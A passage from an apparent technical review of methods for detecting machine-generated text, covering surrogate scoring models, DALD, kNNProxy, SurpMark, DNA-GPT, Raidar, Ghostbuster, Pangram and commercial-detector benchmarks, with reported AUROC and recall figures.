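Mireshghallah and colleagues offer two related explanations. One is that a larger model fits human writing better, while a scoring model of any size gives high probability to text from models as large as itself or larger. Their measurements support this. OPT-6.7B gave human text a higher likelihood than OPT-125M did, and usually gave machine text a likelihood about equal to or below that of human text. In the gap formula, a better fit to human writing means a smaller $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)$ and so a weaker signal. Mistakes in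 a small generating model's text would weaken the signal further, because a large scorer gives them low probability.

The other explanation is that long training fits a model so tightly to its data that it gives high probability to a narrower range of texts. To test this, Mireshghallah and colleagues used partly trained versions of the Pythia models as scorers. The AUROC of Pythia 2.8B on ChatGPT text fell from 0.75 after 1,000 training steps to 0.52 after 143,000, while the AUROC of the 70-million-parameter version stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. Since the number of parameters didn't change during training, size alone can't explain the decline. The result is consistent with the tighter-fit explanation, but the researchers didn't directly measure how narrow the range of probable texts had become. Whether the scorer and generator shared an architecture or training data made only a small difference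 to detection.

Later work gives little support to a general rule that smaller scoring models are better. One comparison tested surrogates for Fast-DetectGPT on text from five chatbots, with all of them adjusted using the kNNProxy method described below. Falcon-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.95, GPT-Neo-2.7B had 0.94, and Falcon-7B, the base version of Falcon-7B-Instruct, had 0.84. Instruction tuning can therefore matter more than size for chatbot text.

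Small, old models can still be useful on some text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, measured perplexity with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models on answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B-Instruct and obtained an AUROC of about 0.91. The machine text had lower perplexity than the human text, as the likelihood hypothesis predicts, though they describe this as a "polarity inversion" that they had to correct.

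### DALD: fine-tuning the surrogate

A user with text-only access can collect a model's replies and train a surrogate to predict them. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DALD* (Distribution-Aligned LLMs Detection), do this in three steps:

1. They collect 5,000 prompts and replies from the target model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, which they filtered by date to match the model version. For Claude 3 Opus, they sent WildChat prompts to the model themselves.
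2. They fine-tune a surrogate, usually Llama 2 7B, to predict the replies. They use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This takes less than ten minutes on four A6000 graphics processors.
3. They run an existing detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, with the tuned surrogate.

The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the target's tokens under the surrogate, which equals $H(m)+\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,s)$, where $m$ is the target and $s$ is the surrogate. Training the surrogate can't change the target's entropy, $H(m)$, so it lowers the loss by reducing the divergence that weakens the signal.

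Zeng and colleagues also prove that the tuned surrogate preserves part of the separation between human and machine text. If the Fast-DetectGPT scores of the two differ by at least $\Delta$ under the target model, and the surrogate changes each score by at most $\Delta/3$, they still differ by at least $\Delta/3$ under the surrogate. But the proof assumes that fine-tuning brings the surrogate close to the target in almost every context. The detector also needs the target's predictions in the middle of a human-written text, and the training replies give no direct evidence about those.

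The cleanest test uses the same surrogates before and after tuning. These are the AUROCs on text from Claude 3 Opus:

| Surrogate | Medical answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.95 |

Tuning helped the Llama models much more than GPT-Neo, which had been the best surrogate for news and stories before tuning. On news articles written by GPT-4, tuning Llama 2 raised the AUROC from 0.71 to above 0.99. About 2,000 training samples gave most of the benefit.

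The method calls for training data from the exact version under suspicion, but its results suggest that this is unnecessary. A surrogate tuned only on GPT-4 text scored at least 0.98 on text from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Zeng and colleagues conclude that closed models have similar distributions. Tuning on GPT-4's replies may instead teach a base model the general style of chatbots, much as instruction tuning would. Using Llama 2's chat version as the surrogate would help separate the two explanations.

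### kNNProxy: adjusting predictions from stored examples

Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, leave the surrogate's weights alone and correct its predictions with examples of machine text:

1. The surrogate reads a collection of text from the target or a similar model. At each position, the program stores the surrogate's internal representation of the preceding text, together with the token that came next. The full store in one experiment had about 6 million entries.
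2. When the surrogate reads a suspicious text, the program finds the $k$ stored contexts whose representations are nearest to the current one.
3. It turns the tokens that followed those contexts into a probability distribution, giving more weight to nearer contexts.
4. It mixes this distribution with the surrogate's own prediction and passes the result to a detector.

With $\lambda$ for the weight on the surrogate, the mixture is

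$$\hat p(v)=\lambda\,p_{\text{surrogate}}(v)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{stored}}(v)$$

Suppose the text so far is "She opened the door and saw a", and the surrogate gives "figure" a probability of 0.05 and "heron" 0.02. Four stored contexts are close to this one. "Figure" followed two of them, with a combined weight of 0.7, and "heron" followed none. With $\lambda=0.5$, the probability of "figure" rises to 0.375, so its surprise drops from 3.0 to 1.0. The probability of "heron" falls to 0.01, and its surprise rises from 3.9 to 4.6.

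Wong and colleagues derive a bound on the distance between the stored-example distribution and the target's true one. One term grows with vocabulary size. With 65,000 tokens and 1,024 equally weighted neighbours, that term alone exceeds 5,000, although the distance can never be greater than 2. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at realistic sizes, but it motivates the method's sensible rule of relying less on stored examples when they are far from the current context.

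#### Results on eight chatbots

The main test used text from eight chatbots, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The store contained GPT-4 replies from WildChat, the source Zeng and colleagues had used. The table gives AUROCs for three of the chatbots and the mean for all eight.

| Detector | Scoring models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-J, GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
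| with DALD | Llama 2 7B, tuned and untuned | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| with kNNProxy | Falcon 7B pair | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Binoculars | Falcon 7B pair | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| with DALD | Llama 2 7B, tuned and untuned | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| with kNNProxy | Falcon 7B pair | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Binoculars did worse with DALD on all eight chatbots. Fine-tuning may not be the cause, because the comparison also replaced the Falcon models with Llama 2. Separating the two changes would require testing Binoculars with an ordinary Llama 2 pair. Still, making one model resemble the target won't necessarily improve Binoculars, because its score depends on the relation between two models.

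The table also conflicts with the results of Zeng and colleagues, who reported AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 for Fast-DetectGPT with DALD on GPT-4 text. Wong and colleagues obtained 0.90 using the tuned model that Zeng and colleagues released. The test texts differed, and the model that supplied the alternative tokens may have differed too.

Part of kNNProxy's advantage comes from clipping very low log-probabilities, which keeps a few unlikely tokens from dominating the average. Clipping is unrelated to alignment, and the unadjusted detectors might also have benefited from it. In tests of the individual settings, stored examples raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91, and clipping at −7.5 raised it to 0.94.

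One published example raises doubts about why the method works. Under Falcon-7B, a human answer to a medical question had an average log-likelihood of −2.66, slightly higher than the −2.71 of GPT-4's answer. After the adjustment, the human answer scored −3.35 and GPT-4's scored −2.99, which is the order the detector needs. But both answers had become less probable. In this case, the adjustment worked by lowering the human answer's score more, rather than by bringing the surrogate's predictions closer to GPT-4's words.

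### SurpMark: comparing patterns of surprise

Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, avoid relying on the surrogate's absolute probabilities. They noticed that machine text tends to return to a very predictable token straight after a surprising one, and built a detector called SurpMark around such patterns:

1. A surrogate, normally GPT-2 Large, measures the surprise of every token in a set of human reference texts and a set of machine reference texts.
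2. A clustering program sorts the surprises into about six or seven levels, from predictable to highly surprising.
3. For each set, the detector counts how often one level follows another and makes a table of transition probabilities.
4. It makes the same table for the suspicious text and measures its divergence from each reference table. The text counts as machine-written if it is sufficiently closer to the machine table.

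The measure is a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two tables based on how far each is from a weighted average of both. Chen and Khisti prove that if each level depends only on the previous one, the difference between the two divergences is a log-likelihood ratio for the sequence of levels. The detector thus applies the idea behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma to this sequence, which is much simpler than the text.

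In an invented example with two levels, predictable and surprising, a predictable token follows a surprising one 60% of the time in the human references and 80% of the time in the machine references. A suspicious text has 40 surprising tokens, and a predictable one follows 31 of them. The log-likelihood ratio for these transitions is $31\log(0.8/0.6)+9\log(0.2/0.4)$, or about 2.7, so the pattern is about 15 times as probable under the machine table. This calculation does not use the text's average surprise.

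More levels capture finer patterns but leave fewer examples of each transition. According to Chen and Khisti's analysis, the best number of levels grows with the fifth root of the amount of reference text, so doubling the number of levels requires 32 times as much text.

On news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories written by GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark had an AUROC of 0.78 with six levels and 0.81 with seven. Log-likelihood and Binoculars both had 0.50, no better than chance, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.43. Chen and Khisti explain that the distributions of surprise in human text and in text from stronger models have become almost identical, but the transitions between levels still differ.

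The comparison is uneven, though, because SurpMark had 300 human references and 300 texts from the generator under test for each kind of text, and the zero-shot detectors used neither. Many of the other detectors also improved with a stronger surrogate than GPT-2 Large, particularly on GPT-5-Chat's stories, whereas SurpMark's performance changed little.

SurpMark can use references on a different subject from the suspicious text. On restaurant and business reviews, its AUROC was 0.90 with reviews as references, 0.88 with stories and 0.85 with scientific abstracts. Chen and Khisti warn that human texts from the surrogate's training data may have unusually smooth patterns of surprise, which could lead to false accusations.

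### Combining several scoring models

Mitchell and colleagues suggested combining surrogates, since no single one was best for every generating model. Ong and Quek (2024), in *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection*, tested the idea using separate DetectGPT scores from five small models. The texts were English and German news from GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-Neo-125M. Ong and Quek ran tests with and without the generating model among the scorers, and the figures below come from the tests without it.

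A single remaining model had an average AUROC of 0.61. Taking the mean or median of the remaining models' scores raised this to 0.73, while taking the highest score gave only 0.62. The highest score is a poor choice because one badly matched surrogate can decide the result.

But the averages were no better than a good single surrogate. GPT-2 averaged 0.85 on text from the other two generating models, compared with 0.77 for the mean of the group on the same texts. Two of the five scorers were BERT and RoBERTa, which were built to fill in missing tokens rather than predict the next one, and BERT averaged 0.45. An average is useful mainly when the user doesn't know which scorer to trust.

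Training a classifier on the separate scores raised the AUROC to 0.94. A classifier can learn to ignore a bad scorer or even reverse its score. However, Ong and Quek trained theirs on labelled texts from the same model whose output it then had to detect. LLMDet is also a trained detector that combines perplexities from several surrogates.

### What "unknown generator" means in each test

Researchers often call the generating model unknown when the detector only lacks access to its probabilities. Some of their methods still need texts from the suspected model.

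| Test | Texts the detector had from the generating model |
|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT on ChatGPT and GPT-4 | None |
| DALD, main test | 5,000 replies from the same version |
| DALD tuned on GPT-4, tested on other models | None |
| kNNProxy on eight chatbots | GPT-4 replies only |
| SurpMark on GPT-5-Chat | 300 texts for each kind of writing |
| Ong and Quek's trained classifiers | Labelled examples |

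kNNProxy's results can depend heavily on which model's text is in its store. Wong and colleagues tested it with Binoculars on DetectRL, which also includes paraphrased and deliberately altered machine text. When the store held training texts from Claude Instant, the AUROC on that model's text was above 0.99, against 0.55 for Binoculars alone. They then filled the store with text from one model and tested on the others, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Text from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or Llama 2 gave F1 scores of at least 0.95 on the other models in that group, but only 0.68 to 0.76 on Claude Instant. With Fast-DetectGPT in place of Binoculars, the scores on Claude Instant were about 0.5.

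Examples from another developer's model are sometimes a better substitute than examples from the same developer. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a store of older Claude text gave an AUROC of 0.92 and a store of GPT-4 text gave 0.97. Wong and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's greater strength, though differences between the collections of text could also have contributed.

A stricter test keeps the generating model out of every stage of preparation. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) excludes both the generating model and the method used to disguise the text from its training examples. The detector still needs human texts from the relevant field, but its machine examples may come from any available model. A teacher could meet these requirements with old student essays and a few chatbot essays on the same subjects, without knowing which chatbot a student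 might have used.

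## Detection from text alone

When a provider withholds its model's probabilities, a detector can use probabilities from a surrogate model or work from the text alone. Some text-only detectors ask a chatbot to continue, rewrite or restore a passage, then measure how close the result is to the original. Others are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human-written or machine-written.

### DNA-GPT: regenerating the second half

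Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-GPT*, observed that a chatbot given the same opening several times tends to write similar continuations, while people's continuations vary more. Their detector uses this in four steps:

1. It cuts the passage in half.
2. It sends the first half to the suspected model, with the original prompt if the user knows it, and collects about ten continuations.
3. It finds the phrases of 4 to 25 words that each continuation shares with the real second half.
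4. It averages the overlap, giving longer phrases more weight. A high score suggests a machine.

With $Y_0$ for the real second half, $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ for the continuations and $G_n(Y)$ for the set of $n$-word phrases in a text, the score is

$$\text{BScore}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=4}^{25}n\log n\;\frac{|G_n(Y_k)\cap G_n(Y_0)|}{|Y_k|\,|G_n(Y_0)|}$$

#### How agreement stands in for probability

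If three of ten continuations contain a phrase, the model's probability of using that phrase after this opening is roughly 0.3. Apart from the adjustment for length, the score averages these estimates over all the phrases in the real second half. It uses short phrases because they can recur often enough to count, while a whole text almost never recurs.

Word sequences recur more often when the model's distribution is more concentrated. Two independent draws from the same distribution match with probability $\sum_v p(v)^2$. For the four words that could follow "So long and thanks for", this probability is 0.33 under pure sampling, so four such positions in a row all match 1.2% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a match rises to 0.45 for one position and 4.3% for four in a row. The method should therefore work best on text from a model with predictable output.

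Experiments support this. Yang and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.7, and detection got worse when they raised it. Dubois and colleagues got poor results from DNA-GPT except at low temperatures or small top-p values, though they suspect their set-up differed too much from the one DNA-GPT was designed for.

Counting phrases also loses information. Yang and colleagues built a second version for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which did return probabilities. This version subtracts the average log-probability of the continuations from the log-probability of the real second half. On medical answers, it caught 97% of the machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, while phrase overlap caught 29%.

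#### Results on GPT-4

The next table gives the phrase-overlap results for a 2023 version of GPT-4, with ten continuations per text. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Kind of text | AUROC, prompt known | Recall | AUROC, prompt unknown | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers | 0.99 | 91% | 0.99 | 85% |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.97 | 75% | 0.95 | 55% |
| Medical answers | 0.96 | 50% | 0.91 | 15% |
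| News | 0.88 | 30% | 0.94 | 12% |

Without the prompt, the detector caught only one machine-written news text in eight, despite an AUROC of 0.94. With the prompt, it did about as well as a classifier OpenAI offered at the time, which caught 52% of machine-written medical answers and 31% of machine-written news.

A model that has memorised a human text may reproduce it, which would make the human text look machine-written. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues collected recent Reddit answers, and abstracts that appeared on *Nature*'s website on the day of the experiment.

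They found that five to ten continuations were usually enough. Their theoretical analysis suggests that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between human and machine text, so halving the gap would require four times as many calls to the model.

### Raidar: counting a chatbot's edits

Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *Raidar*, asked a chatbot to polish, rewrite or shorten the whole passage, and found that it changed human writing more than machine writing. They attribute the difference to the high probability a model already assigns to machine text, which leads it to make fewer changes.

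Their similarity score is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another:

$$D=1-\frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The method counts character edits, but an example is easier to follow with word edits. In a restaurant review from the paper, a customer calls the service "a little high falutin'" and the burger "THE BEST BURGER EVER". GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked to make the review concise, replaced most of it with a sentence that begins "Despite the pretentious service and long wait". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the review has 30 words and the rewrite takes 19 word edits, so the similarity is 1 − 19/30, or 0.37.

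The 19-word machine-written version of the review already began "Despite the slightly pretentious service". GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped "slightly" and "undeniably", changed "restaurant" to "place" and made a few other small cuts. These six edits gave a similarity of 0.68.

This example makes the method look better than it is. Mao and colleagues had generated the machine reviews by asking for "a very short and concise review", so a model asked to make them concise had less to change. Their other rewriting prompts avoid this problem.

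They also tried two variations. In one, the chatbot transforms the text, for example by reversing its meaning, then rewrites it and undoes the transformation. The other compares several rewrites with one another. In each case, a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, learns from labelled examples to judge from the similarities whether a machine wrote the text.

The table gives F1 scores for the basic method, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for the rewriting. The machine texts came from OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation. The last row gives the score for calling every text machine-written, calculated from the full data set sizes.

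| Detector | News | Stories | Essays | Code | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raidar | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Everything machine | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Raidar was clearly useful on code, reviews and abstracts, but it barely beat the trivial rule on news and stories. Many of the news and story texts were very short, with a median length of 38 words for human-written news and 21 for human-written stories.

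A writer can also evade the method. When Mao and colleagues told the generating model to write text that another GPT would change a lot, the F1 score on code fell from 0.95 to 0.26. Training the classifier on texts from other prompts, including a different evasive prompt, raised the score to 0.89.

The proposed explanation implies that a chatbot edits text less when it rates the text higher, but human readers may prefer different text. Three participants compared 20 pairs of abstracts and preferred the machine-written one only 27% of the time.

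### AuthentiGPT: restoring missing words

In AuthentiGPT, Guo and Yu hid 8% of a passage's words and asked the chatbot GPT-3.5 Turbo to fill them in. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how similar the restored text was to the original. They repeated this ten times and averaged the similarities.

This method also uses agreement with the original text as a proxy for probability. If the chatbot fills each gap by sampling, its chance of restoring the original word is the probability it assigns to that word given the text on both sides. Comparing meanings instead of exact words gives partial credit for synonyms.

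Guo and Yu tested the method on biomedical questions and answers. They took 100 human-written pairs from the PubMedQA collection. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rewrote these pairs and also wrote 100 new ones. Twenty labelled examples were enough to set the boundary between human and machine text, and they tested the method on most of the remaining pairs.

AuthentiGPT's AUROC was 0.92, against 0.91 for the commercial detector Originality.AI and 0.80 for GPTZero. At the chosen threshold, AuthentiGPT detected 90% of GPT-4's new pairs but only 53% of GPT-4's rewrites. It also wrongly flagged 14% of the human pairs, far too many to justify accusing anyone.

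Asking a chatbot directly whether a machine wrote the text gave worse results. GPT-4 recognised nearly all the machine texts but also labelled 81% of the human texts as machine-written.

### Ghostbuster: a classifier that uses weaker models

Trained classifiers need no chatbot at the time of detection. They learn from examples which features separate the two kinds of text, and those features may include probabilities. Verma, Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in *Ghostbuster*, combined probabilities from four models weaker than the one under suspicion:

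1. A single-word frequency model, a three-word model and two early GPT-3 base models, ada and davinci, each give a probability to every token of a document.
2. A search program combines these lists of probabilities, for example by subtracting one from another, and reduces each result to a single number, such as its mean or variance.
3. The program keeps the numbers that best separate human from machine text. A logistic regression uses them together with seven simpler features, based on word lengths and the largest token probabilities.

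One possible feature is each token's probability under davinci divided by its probability under the single-word model, averaged over all tokens. This measures how much the context helps predict the words, which perplexity under davinci alone cannot show.

Verma and colleagues trained and tested the system on news, creative writing and student essays, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the machine-written versions. The table gives F1 scores. For each of the last three columns, the trained detectors used training data from only the other two kinds of writing. RoBERTa is a neural network they fine-tuned on the same data.

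| Detector | All three kinds | New: news | New: creative writing | New: essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under davinci | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A perplexity threshold learned from news and essays did not work on creative writing. RoBERTa did nearly as well as Ghostbuster on the kinds of writing they had trained on, but its performance dropped much more on essays when it had not trained on them. Restricting Ghostbuster's classifier to a few combinations of probabilities seems to have kept it from learning details of particular subjects.

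Ghostbuster's advantage disappeared on short passages. In the Raidar tests, its F1 score was 0.52 on news paragraphs and 0.41 on stories, both lower than the score from labeling every passage machine-written. Verma and colleagues had worked with whole documents when they developed Ghostbuster.

### Pangram: a classifier without probability scores

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network that reads a text and returns a score. Emi and Spero (2024) describe the version their company offered in July 2024 in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They wanted it to learn patterns of writing from examples "rather than relying on probability estimates from less capable models", partly because perplexity detectors misclassify human texts that are in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence.

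Emi and Spero picked the human training texts from a pool of about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier. For each one, a chatbot wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. If the original was an 80-word, two-star review of a business, the prompt asked for an 80-word, two-star review of the same business. Without such matching, the network could learn that some topics or lengths are typical of machines.

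Adding more random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, because most pairs were too easy to teach the network anything. Emi and Spero therefore looked for difficult ones:

1. They trained a first version and ran it on the large pool of human documents.
2. They collected the documents that it wrongly flagged as machine-written.
3. A chatbot wrote a mirror of each one, and they added both texts to the training data.
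4. They retrained the network and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

In the third step, the network was trained on each wrongly flagged human text together with its mirror, a machine-written counterpart, so it had to find a difference between the two. If it had received only the human texts, it could have learned to label every text of that kind as human.

The false-positive rate on human documents kept out of this process fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. These documents came from the same kinds of sources as the training data, so writing from other kinds of sources is a harder test. Emi and Spero left email out of training, and they report its false-positive rate as 0.8% in one place and 0.00% in another.

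They also report 99% accuracy on 1,976 documents, including text from eight models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. On seven open models absent from the training data, recall was at least 99.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. The company chose the texts and ran these tests itself.

Pangram does not calculate perplexity, and nobody could work out its verdict from a perplexity score, although the detector may have learned that predictable wording is typical of machines. GPTZero stopped using perplexity in 2023. A teacher who says that a commercial detector flagged an essay for "low perplexity" may therefore be describing a method the detector does not use.

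### An outside test of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres: news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set at a temperature of 0.7.

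They first set each detector's threshold to the one that worked best for it in each genre. Pangram wrongly flagged between 0% and 0.8% of human passages, depending on the genre, and missed at most 2% of any model's texts in any genre. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of human passages and missed up to 7% of machine ones, while OriginalityAI wrongly flagged up to 2.2% and missed up to 5%. RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages.

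These thresholds treat a false accusation and a missed machine text as equally bad. Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors under a fixed limit on the false-positive rate, which they call a policy cap. The table shows the share of machine texts the detectors missed under a 0.5% cap.

| Detector | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
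| OriginalityAI | 7.2% | 23.0% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

GPTZero's row understates the detector's performance. Its scores cluster at the extremes, and it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. With a 1% cap, it missed 0.2% to 2.9% of machine texts, fewer than OriginalityAI for every model except Gemini.

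Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram still missed no more than 5% of the rewritten texts in any genre. OriginalityAI missed up to 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

The test probably makes all the detectors look somewhat better than they would in use, because it set thresholds on the same passages it used to measure errors. Half of the passages were excerpts from novels published before 2000, which may be unusually easy to tell from a 2025 chatbot's prose. Pangram may also have seen some of the passages in training, because its developers picked its training texts from a pool that included millions of reviews and books, and Jabarian and Imas took their passages from public collections. The corpus is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, since one error in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%.

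None of the four was a zero-shot likelihood detector. *DetectZoo* (2026) later reran a range of academic detectors on news texts that six models had generated, expanded, polished or rewritten. Trained detectors, such as ImBD, performed much better than the others. Rewritten text was the hardest to detect and fully generated text the easiest. On ChatGPT's texts, the detectors' average AUROC was only 0.64.

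### Cost, explanation and retraining

A likelihood detector such as Fast-DetectGPT needs one or two runs of a small open model, which a user can do on a single graphics card. Regeneration takes more computation because a model must write new text one token at a time. For a 300-token passage, ten DNA-GPT continuations of 150 tokens each add up to 1,500 new tokens. Raidar can work with a single rewrite, but each additional prompt requires another call. A classifier takes a lot of computation to train but then needs only one run per text. In the 2025 test, the average fee per passage was 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.1 cents for OriginalityAI and 5.7 cents for GPTZero.

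DNA-GPT gives the clearest evidence for its verdicts, because it can list the phrases that the passage shares with the regenerated continuations. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, 3 of 20 continuations shared long stretches of wording with the passage. A teacher could show the shared phrases to a student, who might reply that they are standard in the subject. Raidar can display a chatbot's edits, and a likelihood detector can colour each word by its probability, as GLTR does. Neither display shows that a machine chose the words. A neural classifier's score comes with no such evidence unless the company adds a separate explanation.

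DNA-GPT needs no retraining when a new model appears, but it needs access to the suspected model, which the provider may change or withdraw after the text is written. Raidar can use one chatbot to detect another's text, but its F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 on code and from 0.82 to 0.74 on abstracts when Mao and colleagues trained it on GPT-3.5 Turbo text and tested it on GPT-4 Turbo text.

Classifiers depend most on new examples. Pangram's results on unfamiliar open models suggest that a classifier trained on many chatbots can recognise text from other models of the same period, but it can fail on much newer ones. OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier, trained on GPT-2 text, had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.78 in Jabarian and Imas's test of 2025 models, depending on the model and genre.

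## How well the signal separates current models from people

Likelihood detectors need no retraining when a new chatbot appears, but they may still fail to detect its text. In their study of Simpson's paradox, Kempton and colleagues tested several of these detectors on text from successive OpenAI models. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.96 on GPT-3.5, 0.79 on GPT-4 and 0.63 on GPT-5.4. The AUROC for plain log-likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and then to 0.56, which is only slightly better than guessing.

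### The decline since GPT-3.5

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts came from RAID, which pairs human texts with machine texts on the same titles. A typical prompt asks for a recipe with a given title. Kempton and colleagues used the machine texts generated by pure sampling, then sent the same prompts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at their default settings.

Every detector used OPT-125M as its scoring model except Binoculars, which used a pair of Falcon 3 7B models. Each detector scored only the first 200 tokens of each text. Fast-DetectGPT's score grows with length, so without this limit a difference in length could be mistaken for a difference in wording. The limit also makes detection harder than on whole articles.

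The table gives AUROCs, with Fast-DetectGPT's recall at a 1% false-positive rate in the last column.

| Generating model | Log-likelihood | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 13% |

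Most of the drop in log-likelihood's AUROC came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the trend after that is uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about three years newer than GPT-4 but no harder to detect by AUROC. Binoculars did slightly better on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4. But at a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT missed at least five in six texts from every model after GPT-3.5.

Kempton and colleagues warn against comparing data sets directly, because they can differ in subject, prompts and length. They know of no large public data set that covers the leading models over several years. In their own tests on peer reviews of machine-learning papers, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.64 on reviews by GPT-4o, 0.61 on those by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.54 on those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are older than GPT-5.4, but their reviews were about as hard to detect as its RAID texts, or harder, so the kind of text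 can matter as much as the age of the model.

Some recent studies report strong results because they use text from older models. Baidya and colleagues, for example, measured the perplexity of text from GPT-3.5 and from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they ran at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p cut-off. Measured with GPT-Neo-125M, a model the size of OPT-125M, median perplexity was 11 for GPT-3.5's answers and 47 for human answers. This gap is far wider than the one between GPT-5.4 and people measured with OPT-125M, although the texts and scoring models differ.

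### Reduced overconfidence as an explanation

Kempton and colleagues attribute the decline to developers reducing the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. This fits the head bias that the DMAP histograms showed in ChatGPT's text. But they infer the change from the detectors' results rather than measuring GPT-5.4's overconfidence. Less overconfidence would narrow the log-likelihood gap by raising $H(m)$, but a rise in $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,s)$, as the generating and scoring models grow apart, would also narrow it. A chatbot from 2026 may use phrasing and refer to events that were rare or absent in the training data of OPT-125M, which dates from 2022. Researchers cannot separate the two causes with a single fixed scoring model, but they could measure both quantities on successive generations of open chatbots, whose own probabilities are available.

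### Simpson's paradox

Kempton and colleagues also argue that detectors fail to use much of the remaining signal. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Suppose each position in a text is either predictable, with one very likely next word, as after "in the United", or open, with many plausible next words, as after "she saw a". The table gives invented average log-likelihoods, with the share of each writer's tokens in brackets.

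| Position | Human tokens | Machine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −1.6 (60%) | −1.2 (40%) |
| Open | −4.2 (40%) | −3.8 (60%) |
| All | −2.64 | −2.76 |

The machine's tokens are more probable than the human's both at open positions, where many next tokens are plausible, and at the other positions, as the likelihood hypothesis predicts. They are less probable overall because the machine's text has more open positions.

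Pooling also makes detection harder when people and machines have the same mix of positions on average. In the example, a text with 50% open positions scores 0.52 lower than one with 30%, whoever wrote it. The two writers differ by only 0.4, so variation in the mix can hide that difference.

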